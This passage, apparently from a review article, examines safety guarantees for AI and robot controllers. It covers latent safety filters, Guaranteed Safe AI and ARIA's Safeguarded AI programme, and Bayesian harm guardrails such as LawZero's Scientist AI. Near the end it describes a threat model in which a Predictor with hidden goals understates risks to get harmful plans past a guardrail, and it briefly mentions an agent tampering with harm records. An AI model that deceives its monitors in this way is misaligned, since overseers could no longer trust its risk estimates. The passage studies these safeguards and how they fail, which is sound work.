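where z′ is the predicted next state. V is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can. If a robot arm yanks an open bag of sweets upwards too fast, ℓ may still be positive while the sweets are in the bag, but V is already negative because nothing can prevent the spill. The filter lets the robot's usual policy act while V stays above a small margin, and otherwise applies the action with the highest V.

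In a simulated task among objects that could topple, the filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with the unfiltered policy. The filter had no proof of safety, because the latent state in one task had 544 numbers and Nakamura and colleagues could only approximate V with reinforcement learning. They note that even an exact V would assure only that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

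Later versions changed how the filter acts. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) corrects actions smoothly instead of switching to a backup, and *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user change what counts as a failure while the robot is running.

### Hazards outside the training data

A world model's predictions can be badly wrong in situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car with two obstacles, one of which the car never entered in the training data. When the car drove into that obstacle in the model, the model predicted that it would jump instantly to a safe place. A safety filter trained on such predictions learns to treat the obstacle as harmless.

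UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure, so the filter avoids unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards. This measure of disagreement distinguishes unfamiliarity from ordinary randomness. In a simulated task run from 1,000 random starting positions, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one.

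| Filter | Failures | Safe successes | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| UNISafe with ignorance and randomness combined | 18% | 54% | 28% |

The uncertainty estimate cut failures by a third compared with the plain filter, but the robot left more tasks unfinished. Combining the two sources of uncertainty lowered the failure rate slightly further, though the robot got stuck in more than a quarter of the runs.

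UNISafe sets its disagreement threshold by conformal prediction, which guarantees a limit on how often the filter wrongly flags a familiar situation as unfamiliar. The guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar situations that the filter misses, because that would require a representative sample of situations nobody has recorded. Seo and colleagues say that their assurance covers only this component, not the whole filter, and that the model may still predict wrongly in a familiar situation.

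Disagreement among the networks was a useful warning in the block task, but it gave no warning in a test from *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026). The test added a slippery zone in which a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks had all learned the old speed, so they agreed on the wrong prediction until the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi, a filter that adapts when its own safety values become inconsistent, also failed to react in time, because those values came from the same faulty model and stayed consistent with each other.

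Long predictions pose a similar problem. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that in the latent world model of Dreamer, a widely used reinforcement-learning system, long predicted sequences drift towards regions with plenty of training data. The networks' predictions agree there, so the estimated uncertainty falls while the prediction error grows.

### Measuring the error during use

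Cao and Bansal compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. Their filter draws a ball around the next prediction, with a radius based on recent prediction errors, and uses the lowest V within it. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply, the ball expanded, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

They set the radius with adaptive conformal inference, which needs no exchangeability. Let α be the fraction of steps in which the error may exceed the radius. After each step the method updates a working value

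α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_t and enlarges the next radius. With Cao and Bansal's settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.04. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row take it to zero, where the radius is at its cap. On their robot, which acted 15 times a second, that takes a third of a second.

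With these settings, the fraction of misses over T steps is guaranteed to differ from α by at most 17/T. This guarantee does not limit when the misses occur, and they are most likely when conditions suddenly change. The cap on the radius also reintroduces the assumption of exchangeability, because Cao and Bansal choose the cap from recorded runs. For the settings they used on the physical robot, their theorem guarantees with 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 56% of the steps in a ten-second run. They acknowledge that the filter's recovery actions may violate exchangeability and that the method offers no formal guarantee of safety.

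The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. A robot had to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan, and the tests replayed recorded throws with each filter active. When the world model received delayed images, UNISafe rescued twice as many failed throws as the best competing filter. It did about as well on sudden forceful throws, which looked unfamiliar. In a separate simulation, it had the lowest failure rate under altered conditions, though it often stalled.

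Measured error also has a limitation: it appears only after the model has been wrong at least once, which is too late for a hazard that causes harm in a single step. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses cases where the same action can have different outcomes. For example, when a robot slides a fried egg off a spatula, the same motion may succeed or flip the egg, depending on how much oil is underneath. The method looks for the most harmful outcome that the world model treats as plausible and chooses an action that works even then. In safety filtering on a physical arm, it reduced failures from 44% to 13%. The set of plausible outcomes surrounds the model's predictions, so it may not contain effects that were absent from the training data.

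### Hazards the sensors do not show

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested hazards that a colour camera cannot see. In one task, a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. With a thermal camera, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only a colour camera, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials.

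The researchers then trained a model that received only colour images but had to reproduce the thermal images as well. The filter based on this model ran without the thermal camera and lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model had learned that lifting helps but still could not determine how hot the wax was, so the filter intervened earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

The other task involved an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera shows a spill once it happens but not whether one is coming. The world model trained on colour images gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused one. Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to correct the threshold, with 50 recorded spills and a target of 12%.

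| Sensors | Acceptable predicted risk after calibration | Full bottles spilled | Empty bottles the robot was free to tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 2% | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 24% | 14% | 60% |

The calibration worked as the theory predicts, and both systems spilled at close to the target rate. But the system without touch achieved this by blocking most harmless movements, because it could not tell a full bottle from an empty one.

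### Hazards the encoder discards

The encoder may leave out a hazard that the camera shows. Mootz and colleagues had a planner steer a ball through a simulated maze with one block in a random place. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's latent state did not record it. They built one filter on that latent state and another on a separate encoder trained only to predict danger, and calibrated both to let through 2% of dangerous actions.

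| | World model's latent state | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Accepted among those the block made dangerous | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 16% |

The filter on the world model's latent state met its target even though it could barely detect the block, because it refused enough other dangerous actions to keep the average failure rate down. If the robot moved to a place where blocks caused most of the danger, its failure rate would approach 15%, and the 2% certificate would no longer apply because the new cases would not be exchangeable with the old. Adding the danger labels to the world model's own training helped little, and the resulting filter still accepted 11.6% of the actions that the block made dangerous.

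The planner reached 39% of reachable goals with the world model's latent state, and 72% with either the separate encoder or no filter. Without a filter, the ball hit a wall or the block in nearly half of the runs. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and leave extending the bound to actions that a planner chooses for future work.

More monitoring cannot always recover what the encoder dropped. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system whose latent model is exact and always indicates safety while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. A simple system shows how this can happen. Let the encoder keep p and drop q, where

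p(t+1) = 0.5p(t) + u(t) and q(t+1) = 1.1q(t),

and let the system fail when q exceeds 1. The latent model predicts p perfectly, so neither prediction error nor disagreement reveals anything. If q starts at 0.1, the system fails after 25 steps. If the factor is 0.9 instead of 1.1, q shrinks by itself, and a designer who knows a limit on its starting value can allow for it with a fixed margin. Mootz and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear systems, under some further conditions. A certificate on the latent state carries over to the physical system when the discarded safety-relevant behaviour dies out, and cannot do so otherwise.

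### What keeps learning during use

Safe Bayesian optimisation updates its estimate after every trial during use, but the kernel and the limit B or L stay fixed. In the standard recipe for robust control from finite data, learning ends before the controller starts. In the latent filters described here, the world model and V are also trained before use and then kept fixed. During use, *AnySafe* changes the definition of failure, and Cao and Bansal's filter changes only the radius of its ball.

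A fixed model avoids the parameter drift that can occur in an adaptive controller, but it cannot adjust when the floor becomes slippery. Refitting the world model would address this but void the calibration, because the conformal theorem requires the encoder and the score to be final before anyone looks at the calibration cases. After each update, the engineer therefore needs a fresh set of dangerous actions, at least 49 for a rate of 2%. These are easy to collect in simulation, but on a physical robot each one is an accident or a near miss.

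## Guaranteed Safe AI and its world model

Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to build world models that experts can examine, and to let an AI system act only after a computer has checked a proof that the action is safe in such a model. A robot's latent safety filter, by contrast, depends on a world model that nobody can read. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the approach. The paper's seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

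Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI argue that testing cannot show a powerful AI to be safe, because testers may miss a dangerous failure. They compare present AI to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Fewer than 0.4% now fail per decade, an improvement they credit to better theory.

### World model, specification and verifier

The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The safety specification gives each combination of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody is harmed. The verifier computes or bounds that score, and the AI may act only if the result is in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set that range through public deliberation.

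The formal definition of a Guaranteed Safe AI system has four components: a policy, a world model, a specification and a verifier. A separate condition connects the model to the real world by requiring that the model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. The verifier cannot check this condition because it has access only to the model, not to the real world. The condition therefore has the same role as realizability in learning theory and the model class in adaptive control.

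The AI can remain a black box because it proposes an action along with a proof, and a simple program checks the proof. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check one. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary tests near the bottom. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier can bound how much it has not yet covered. At level 9, it gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure.

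### Where the world model comes from

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models, by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people have written |
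| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Latent safety filters use level 1 models. Bengio's Scientist AI, which weighs many theories by the evidence for them, belongs at level 2. The test at that level can reveal that a learned model omits something scientists know, but it can't detect an omission that scientists share. An audit at level 3 has a similar weakness, since auditors find omissions only if they think to look for them.

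Level 4 does not close the gap, because someone still has to list the parts of the system correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that present physics is accurate for everything today's AI systems do, and they name the enormous computation as a main difficulty. But the laws of physics do not specify how many solar panels a region has or at what voltage they switch off.

Level 5 avoids the problem but works only for some requirements. Without a world model, a verifier can prove statements about an AI's inputs and outputs, but not about whether an output hurts someone. One system can also mix levels, using strict models of its own sensors and looser models of the people around it.

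### Uncertainty about the model

Dalrymple and colleagues expect models to be uncertain and want the proof to account for this. If evidence supports several models, the verifier can weight them by probability. If nobody can justify a probability, as with much human behaviour, the model can be nondeterministic, meaning that it lists a set of possible behaviours, and the proof must then hold for every one of them.

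They also give a simple formula for the chance that the model is wrong altogether. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof covering n steps meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose an AI makes a decision every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year, and regulators accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year, a limit often used for nuclear plants. Then ε has to be about one in a billion. Engineers would need about 30,000 years of error-free operation to support that figure with 95% confidence from the operating record alone. The formula gives the accuracy the model needs, but in practice engineers have to establish that accuracy mostly from knowledge of the system.

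The value of ε also depends on the policy. An AI that searches for high-reward actions that pass the proof may favour those whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly, as policies trained in learned world models do. An ε measured under the old controller can then be too low for the new one.

People may also change their behaviour in response to the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles safely before other drivers become more aggressive towards such cars. They use the example to show the limits of testing, but it applies equally to a world model that describes the drivers' old habits.

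### One decision on a power grid

In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) recommends this approach for electricity grids. Experts would turn requirements such as a minimum voltage or reserve of backup power into equations. The AI would prove that its actions meet the requirements, and a separate program would check the proof.

In an invented example, a grid with a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV) has six gas plants running on a sunny day, and an AI proposes to switch off two of them to save fuel. Besides supplying energy, the plants absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work and raises the voltage if nothing absorbs it. With all six plants running, the voltage is between 410 and 416 kV, depending on demand. Switching off a plant raises it by 5 kV.

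| Part | Content | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| World model | With two plants off, the voltage is 420 to 426 kV; losing another adds 5 kV | No, it leaves out small solar plants that disconnect |
| Specification | The voltage stays below 435 kV even if one more plant fails | Yes |
| Verifier | 426 + 5 = 431, which is below 435, so the AI may proceed | Yes, for this model |

The region also has 2,000 megawatts (MW) of small solar plants, which switch themselves off when the voltage is too high. Suppose 120 MW disconnect for every kilovolt (kV) above 425. These plants also absorb reactive power, so the voltage rises by 1 kV for every 100 MW lost. An excess of 1 kV therefore adds another 1.2 kV, which adds another 1.44 kV, and so on. Starting from 426 kV, the voltage passes 435 kV in the sixth round, after nearly 1,200 MW of solar has disconnected. This happens without any gas plant failing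 or any error in the proof.

Something similar happened on 28 April 2025, when the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds and more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. An expert panel of ENTSO-E, the European grid operators' association, found many interacting causes, including gaps in voltage and reactive power control. Voltages rose fast and generators disconnected in a cascade (ENTSO-E, 2026). The association calls the blackout the first of its kind.

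At 12:32, before the Iberian blackout, the voltage on the 400 kV network was below 420 kV and there were no notable oscillations. Over the next 57 seconds, 208 MW of wind and solar generation dropped out and the net load on local networks rose by about 317 MW. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel could not tell whether net load rose because small generators, mainly rooftop solar, had disconnected or because people were using more electricity.

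The Iberian blackout shows how easily people prepare for the wrong hazard, although it was not a test of Guaranteed Safe AI, because no AI with a safety proof was running the grid. Five weeks after the blackout, while the investigation was still under way, Dalrymple reported that experts suspected fluctuations in renewable supply and problems with synchronisation. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by British energy researchers, rejects the explanation that there was too much renewable energy. A world model written in June 2025 around the suspected causes might therefore have left out the real ones. Dalrymple's example of a safety requirement was a lower limit on voltage, whereas the Iberian voltage had risen, but a full specification would surely include an upper limit too.

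### The objection that proofs are only about models

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig stated the basic objection in August 2024 on a mailing list for the field, in reply to a message from Omohundro (2024), *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*. Heitzig argued that one can only prove things about a formal model, and since all models are somewhat wrong, it is "unclear what the seeming 'guarantee' actually guarantees". Heitzig was not hostile to the project, and suggested planning for the worst case when probabilities are hard to justify.

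Other critics raise practical objections. Engineers have used formal proofs for decades, but mostly to show that software does what its designers intended, not that a spacecraft will land or a car will avoid a crash. Many of the greatest dangers from AI involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model in enough detail. Even perfect equations would need data about the present state of the world that nobody has. Critics also object that supporters use well-understood, closed systems as evidence that the method is feasible, but justify the need for it by pointing to AI systems that act in the open world.

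Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to a hidden one. In the grid example, an outside engineer could read the model and ask where the small solar plants are, which would be impossible with a black box. But making the beliefs explicit does not make them more accurate, and a regulator who hears the word "guarantee" may check them less carefully.

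"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that if an AI is capable enough to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, then it must be possible to build accurate world models. This argument is less convincing, because an agent can succeed without an accurate model by correcting its mistakes as it goes. The reactor's adaptive controller, for example, brings the temperature to its target without learning the reactor's true parameter. A safety proof also needs a more complete model than an attacker does, because it has to cover everything that could go wrong rather than one plan that works.

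### Wider models and narrower domains

The main technical reply is that a model can be imprecise if it deliberately includes more possibilities than the real system has, which engineers call conservative overapproximation. If everything the real system can do is among the possibilities in the model, then whatever holds for all of them also holds in reality. A weather model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50°C can be completely reliable, though it is too vague for daily forecasts.

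In the grid example, engineers who do not trust the small solar plants could model the possibility that some of these plants disconnect at any moment. The table gives the highest possible voltage if one more gas plant also fails.

| Solar that may disconnect | Six plants running | Five running | Four running | What the verifier permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 421 kV | 426 kV | 431 kV | Switching off two plants |
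| 500 MW | 426 kV | 431 kV | 436 kV | Switching off one |
| 1,000 MW | 431 kV | 436 kV | 441 kV | Keeping all six running |
| 2,000 MW | 441 kV | 446 kV | 451 kV | Nothing |

In reality, running six plants is the only safe option, because with five the voltage can reach 426 kV after a failure and start the cascade. The 500 MW allowance certifies a dangerous decision, even though it looks cautious. The 2,000 MW allowance is certain to cover the model's error, but it rules out every option, including the safe one. The 1,000 MW allowance gives the right answer by luck. A more detailed model could include the 425 kV threshold and permit only the safe option, but the engineers would have to know about the threshold.

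Overapproximation therefore weakens, but does not remove, the assumption that the truth lies in the model class. It works well for quantities that engineers know about but cannot predict, such as demand or the weather, but gives no protection against effects missing from the model. Critics doubt that anyone can build models of complex systems that are wide enough to be sound and narrow enough to be useful. The table shows why this is difficult but does not show that it is impossible, and good limits are available for many engineered systems.

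The same dispute has arisen over machines that make DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using an AI to verify that the risk from a requested sequence stays below a limit. Critics reply that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body. Defenders answer that a cautious check could be much simpler. For instance, it could refuse any sequence that might code for a protein that helps a virus enter human cells. This would block some useful medicines, which may be acceptable. But the check would cover only the harm it describes, so a toxin or a crop disease could get through.

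Defenders also restrict the method to suitable domains. In *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) looks for problems that scientists already understand in principle, that people can measure in enough detail, and that do not depend too sensitively on starting conditions. The problems should be difficult because they have many interacting parts. The restriction is sensible and largely answers the objection about human bodies and minds by excluding them. However, the guarantee then does not cover many of the dangers that motivated the proposal, such as an AI that manipulates the people it talks to.

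Power grids meet these criteria better than most systems, and the same plan lists power dispatch as a possible application. It also lists updating network models to include new rooftop solar installations as a separate task. Even in a well-understood domain, a model that was complete last year may have gaps now.

### Monitoring and switching to a backup

Dalrymple and colleagues propose supplementing the proof by monitoring the system while it runs and disabling the AI at signs that the world model is inaccurate. Switching off some controllers, such as that of a moving car, is unsafe, so a simpler backup has to take over and bring the system to a safe state. Rohrs and colleagues similarly recommended keeping a stable backup for adaptive controllers in 1985. The proof is conditional, so it makes sense to monitor whether its conditions still hold, although some critics find this inconsistent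 because a real guarantee would need no monitor.

A monitor that compares predictions with measurements can miss that the model is wrong. In Åström's example of an adaptive controller, the output was exactly on target while the parameter was wrong. On the invented grid, the voltage with two plants off may stay between 420 and 425 kV for weeks, and all those readings agree with the model. If the voltage goes above 425 kV in one of every 10,000 five-minute periods, the first sign of trouble will come after 35 days on average, when the cascade starts.

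Dalrymple suggests paying special attention to the claims about the environment in the safety proof. This is better than watching only the final output, because a monitor could notice, for example, that a stopped plant adds 7 kV instead of 5. But the proof contains no claims about effects its model leaves out. Engineers could raise the voltage on purpose to see what happens, much as adaptive controllers probe the systems they control, but few grid operators would want to do this while customers are connected.

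Wider models also make monitoring less sensitive. Suppose the AI has switched off one plant and another then fails, so the voltage reaches 426 kV and a cascade begins, with each round taking five seconds. The model without solar losses allows voltages up to 426 kV, so a monitor using it raises the alarm in the first round, 25 seconds before the voltage passes 435 kV. The model that includes a loss of 500 MW allows voltages up to 431 kV, so the alarm comes in the fourth round, leaving only ten seconds.

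The backup has to take effect before the system reaches its limit, including the time needed to detect the problem and switch over. The Iberian grids collapsed in under 90 seconds, so a backup that relied on a person to diagnose the problem would probably have come too late. Restarting a gas plant would not have helped either, because one typically needs minutes to start. Equipment that absorbs reactive power can be much faster if it is already installed and ready.

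One established design makes the proof easier by having the verifier check only that the backup could still rescue the system after the main controller's next step or two. If it couldn't, the backup takes over at once. This requires accurate predictions only over a short horizon. However, the check that the backup could still rescue the system also depends on the world model. If the grid model leaves out the solar cascade, the verifier may classify a state as recoverable when it is already lost.

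For this reason, a backup is most valuable if its own safety depends on weaker assumptions than the main controller's. Dalrymple and colleagues require this in their self-driving car example, where the backup guarantees less but in a wider range of conditions. On the grid, a backup that keeps all six gas plants running doesn't need to predict how solar plants respond above 425 kV, because the voltage never gets that high. But it has to take over before anyone switches the gas plants off.

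### How far the comparison with adaptive control holds

Some failures of adaptive control do not carry over to Guaranteed Safe AI. Parameter drift and bursting happen only when a model or gains keep changing during use, and the proposal does not require this. Experts could audit a world model once, then leave it unchanged and verify every action against it.

Some versions would keep learning. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a neural network that estimates the probabilities of different theories could continue training at run-time. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. If engineers refit the model between periods, they risk the same instability as in repeated identification and redesign. A proof at every round would not prevent this, since each proof would be about the latest model.

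Behaviour that the model leaves out can break a guarantee whether the model is fixed or learned. The invented grid fails for the same reason as the Rohrs plant, although the theorem is correct in both cases. As with that plant's neglected poles, the omitted effect can be harmless under one controller and dangerous under another. Small solar plants may be negligible while people run the grid with wide margins, but become important once an AI learns to save fuel by running it close to the limit.

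Guaranteed Safe AI has an advantage over the adaptive controllers of 1980 because it can include sets of unknown behaviours from the start, as the robust theorems did later, and auditors can read and dispute them. Engineers still have to supply the limits of those sets from outside knowledge, as they do for the cap on an adaptive gain.

### What became of the Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk, ambitious research. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. The original 2024 plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only within verified limits. Human experts would have to audit the world models, because the models would be the "root of trust" for everything else. The plan aimed at levels 2 to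 4 of the ranking.

The work had three areas: a modelling language and proof tools, machine learning, and applications. In April 2025, nine research teams received funding in the applications area, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project dealt with power grids. Its page, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, explains that grid operators do not adopt learned controllers for flexible demand because the controllers lack safety guarantees.

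ARIA planned to grant £18 million to one organisation for machine learning, with applications due by 1 October 2025 (ARIA, *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, 2025). It then stopped the selection and cancelled the whole area. Dalrymple explained in a 28 November interview that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than Dalrymple had expected (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon without it. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been selected.

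ARIA later dropped the next funding round for physical applications as well and turned to cybersecurity. That round was meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI than a general chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan rested on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and rapid progress had since falsified that hypothesis. The existing projects could run to their planned end. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director, and Dalrymple stayed as technical adviser.

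The revised thesis of May 2026 adds a political reason. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. The £18 million went to the modelling and proof tools.

World models are still part of the plan. Ammann wants a common language for describing systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. The language should be able to express both probabilities and uncertainty that has no probabilities assigned to it. For physical systems, the thesis describes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup whose combined behaviour has a certificate. Planning tools would come with guarantees "relative to a formal model". The possible applications still include power dispatch and grid modelling.

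Ammann also explains that as AI gets better at finding proofs, the risk shifts toward the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully. The programme therefore funds tools that search for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. For scientific models of systems whose causes are uncertain, such as epidemics or the economy, the thesis suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. This is a more modest aim, because a consistent model can still be wrong about the world. Ammann also lists critics' concern that a buyer needs some reason to believe that a proof describes the system actually delivered.

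The stated reasons for the change concern the speed of AI progress, the prospects for international agreement and where the money would help most. None of them is that a world model failed, so the change does not refute Guaranteed Safe AI. But the programme also gave up its planned route to testing a proof-carrying controller in a physical setting, so it has not yet produced the evidence that would answer the critics. The thesis leaves open how fast the methods can expand beyond cybersecurity.

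By late November 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Software is an easier place to start because people wrote it and can give the verifier an exact copy. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

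A security proof still depends on a model of what an attacker can do. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding call therefore requires each team to state its threat model and assumptions, and a separate team will attack every verified system. The attacking team can look for weaknesses outside the model as well as mistakes inside it. A failed attack on software also does far less harm than a failed experiment on a national grid.

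## Bayesian guarantees and the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses

An engineer who doubts that small solar plants will stay connected can keep two models of the grid and use measurements to decide between them. Bayesian learning does this for any number of theories. Each theory starts with a prior, the probability that the designer gives it before seeing any data. After each observation, the learner multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of that observation under the theory, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A theory's updated probability is called its posterior.

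Suppose one theory predicts that each of an AI's actions causes harm with probability 1%, another predicts 10%, and both have a prior of one half. A harmless action has probability 0.99 under the first theory and 0.90 under the second, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.1, while a harmful action divides them by 10. After 100 harmless actions, the odds are 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000 to one. A theory with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so a guarantee based on posteriors requires the true theory to have a prior above zero.

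### A cautious bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses posteriors in a guardrail, a check that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. Averaging the estimates of all theories, weighted by their posteriors, can give a figure that is far too low if only a few improbable theories predict harm and one of them is true. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of equally wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The highest risk that any member predicts is at least as high as the true risk. Their theorems extend this idea to theories that are not equally plausible.

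The first theorem assumes independent observations from one fixed source and a finite or countable list of distinct theories. If the true theory has a positive prior, its posterior approaches one as observations accumulate. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, another theory can be picked only if it predicts more harm, so the picked theory's predicted harm is at least as high as the true risk. The theorem guarantees that this bound holds after some number of observations, but does not give the number.

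An AI's observations usually depend on its own earlier actions, so they are not independent. The posterior probability of the true theory may then never approach one, but it is unlikely to fall far below its prior. For any δ, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the posterior never falls below δ times the prior. This is because the inverse of the posterior does not rise on average, and a positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value.

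The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a list of every theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest risk that any theory on the list predicts is then an upper bound on the true risk, for every action and at every moment.

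The designer must choose α without knowing which theory is true, so they must assume a lower limit on the true theory's prior. If that limit is one in 1,000 and the designer wants 99% confidence, α must be below 0.00001. If the leading theory has a posterior of one half, the list can then hold up to about 69,000 theories, and any one of them can block an action by predicting harm.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. There were 1,024 equally probable theories, so the theorem gives a guarantee only for α below 1/1,024. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and the AI rarely blew up the machine but earned little. With α near one, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. For middling values, it performed much like the plain average. Even when the risk of each action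 is limited, the risk accumulates over a game. If each action has a 10% risk of causing an explosion, the probability of an explosion within 25 actions is 93%.

The cautious list helps when data cannot separate two theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records it. The two fit equally well as long as the records are correct, and a small α keeps both on the list. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

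### How Scientist AI would block actions

LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a guardrail of this kind from a system called Scientist AI. The core of Scientist AI is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Training pushes this probability towards the posterior given all the data. Before training, a program labels each record as a fact, such as a measurement or a proved theorem, or as a claim someone made. A flat-earth website's claims enter the data only as things its authors wrote, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether they are true.

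In the guardrail defined in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. The software around the Predictor withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by a set amount. For example, an increase in risk from 0.1% to 0.5% raises the log-odds by 1.6. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will and a 30% chance that releasing this figure will cause harm, so the user gets no answer.

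The same check could block the actions of other AI systems, one of the main uses proposed in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The blocked system then needs a safe backup, as in Guaranteed Safe AI.

This guardrail averages the risk of harm over theories, whereas the 2024 theorems use the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts. Suppose the background risk is 0.1%, and one theory with a posterior of 0.1% predicts that the answer makes harm certain. The average risk rises only to 0.2%, which adds 0.7 to the log-odds, so the answer may pass the check. The 2024 rule would put the risk at 100% as long as that theory still counted as plausible. The average is easier to compute and blocks fewer answers, but the 2024 bound does not apply to it.

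### LawZero's safety case

The 2026 paper is a formal safety case for the Predictor. It is mainly about the danger that training might produce a Predictor with hidden goals, and that this Predictor would understate risks in a coordinated way to get a harmful plan past the guardrail. The paper argues separately for accuracy and for safety.

| Assumption | What it requires | Part |
|---|---|---|
| Realizability | At least one model in the class is correct | Accuracy |
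| Informative data | Growing data eventually reveal all that observation can reveal about the right model | Accuracy |
| Constant mechanisms | Every future event follows a mechanism that also governed some past event | Accuracy |
| Disinterested training | Nothing in training rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers | Safety |
| Limited enrichment | Training does not make dangerous Predictors much more common among those with equal training loss | Safety |
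| Adequate posterior | If the guardrail used the exact posterior, the total added risk would stay below a limit | Safety |

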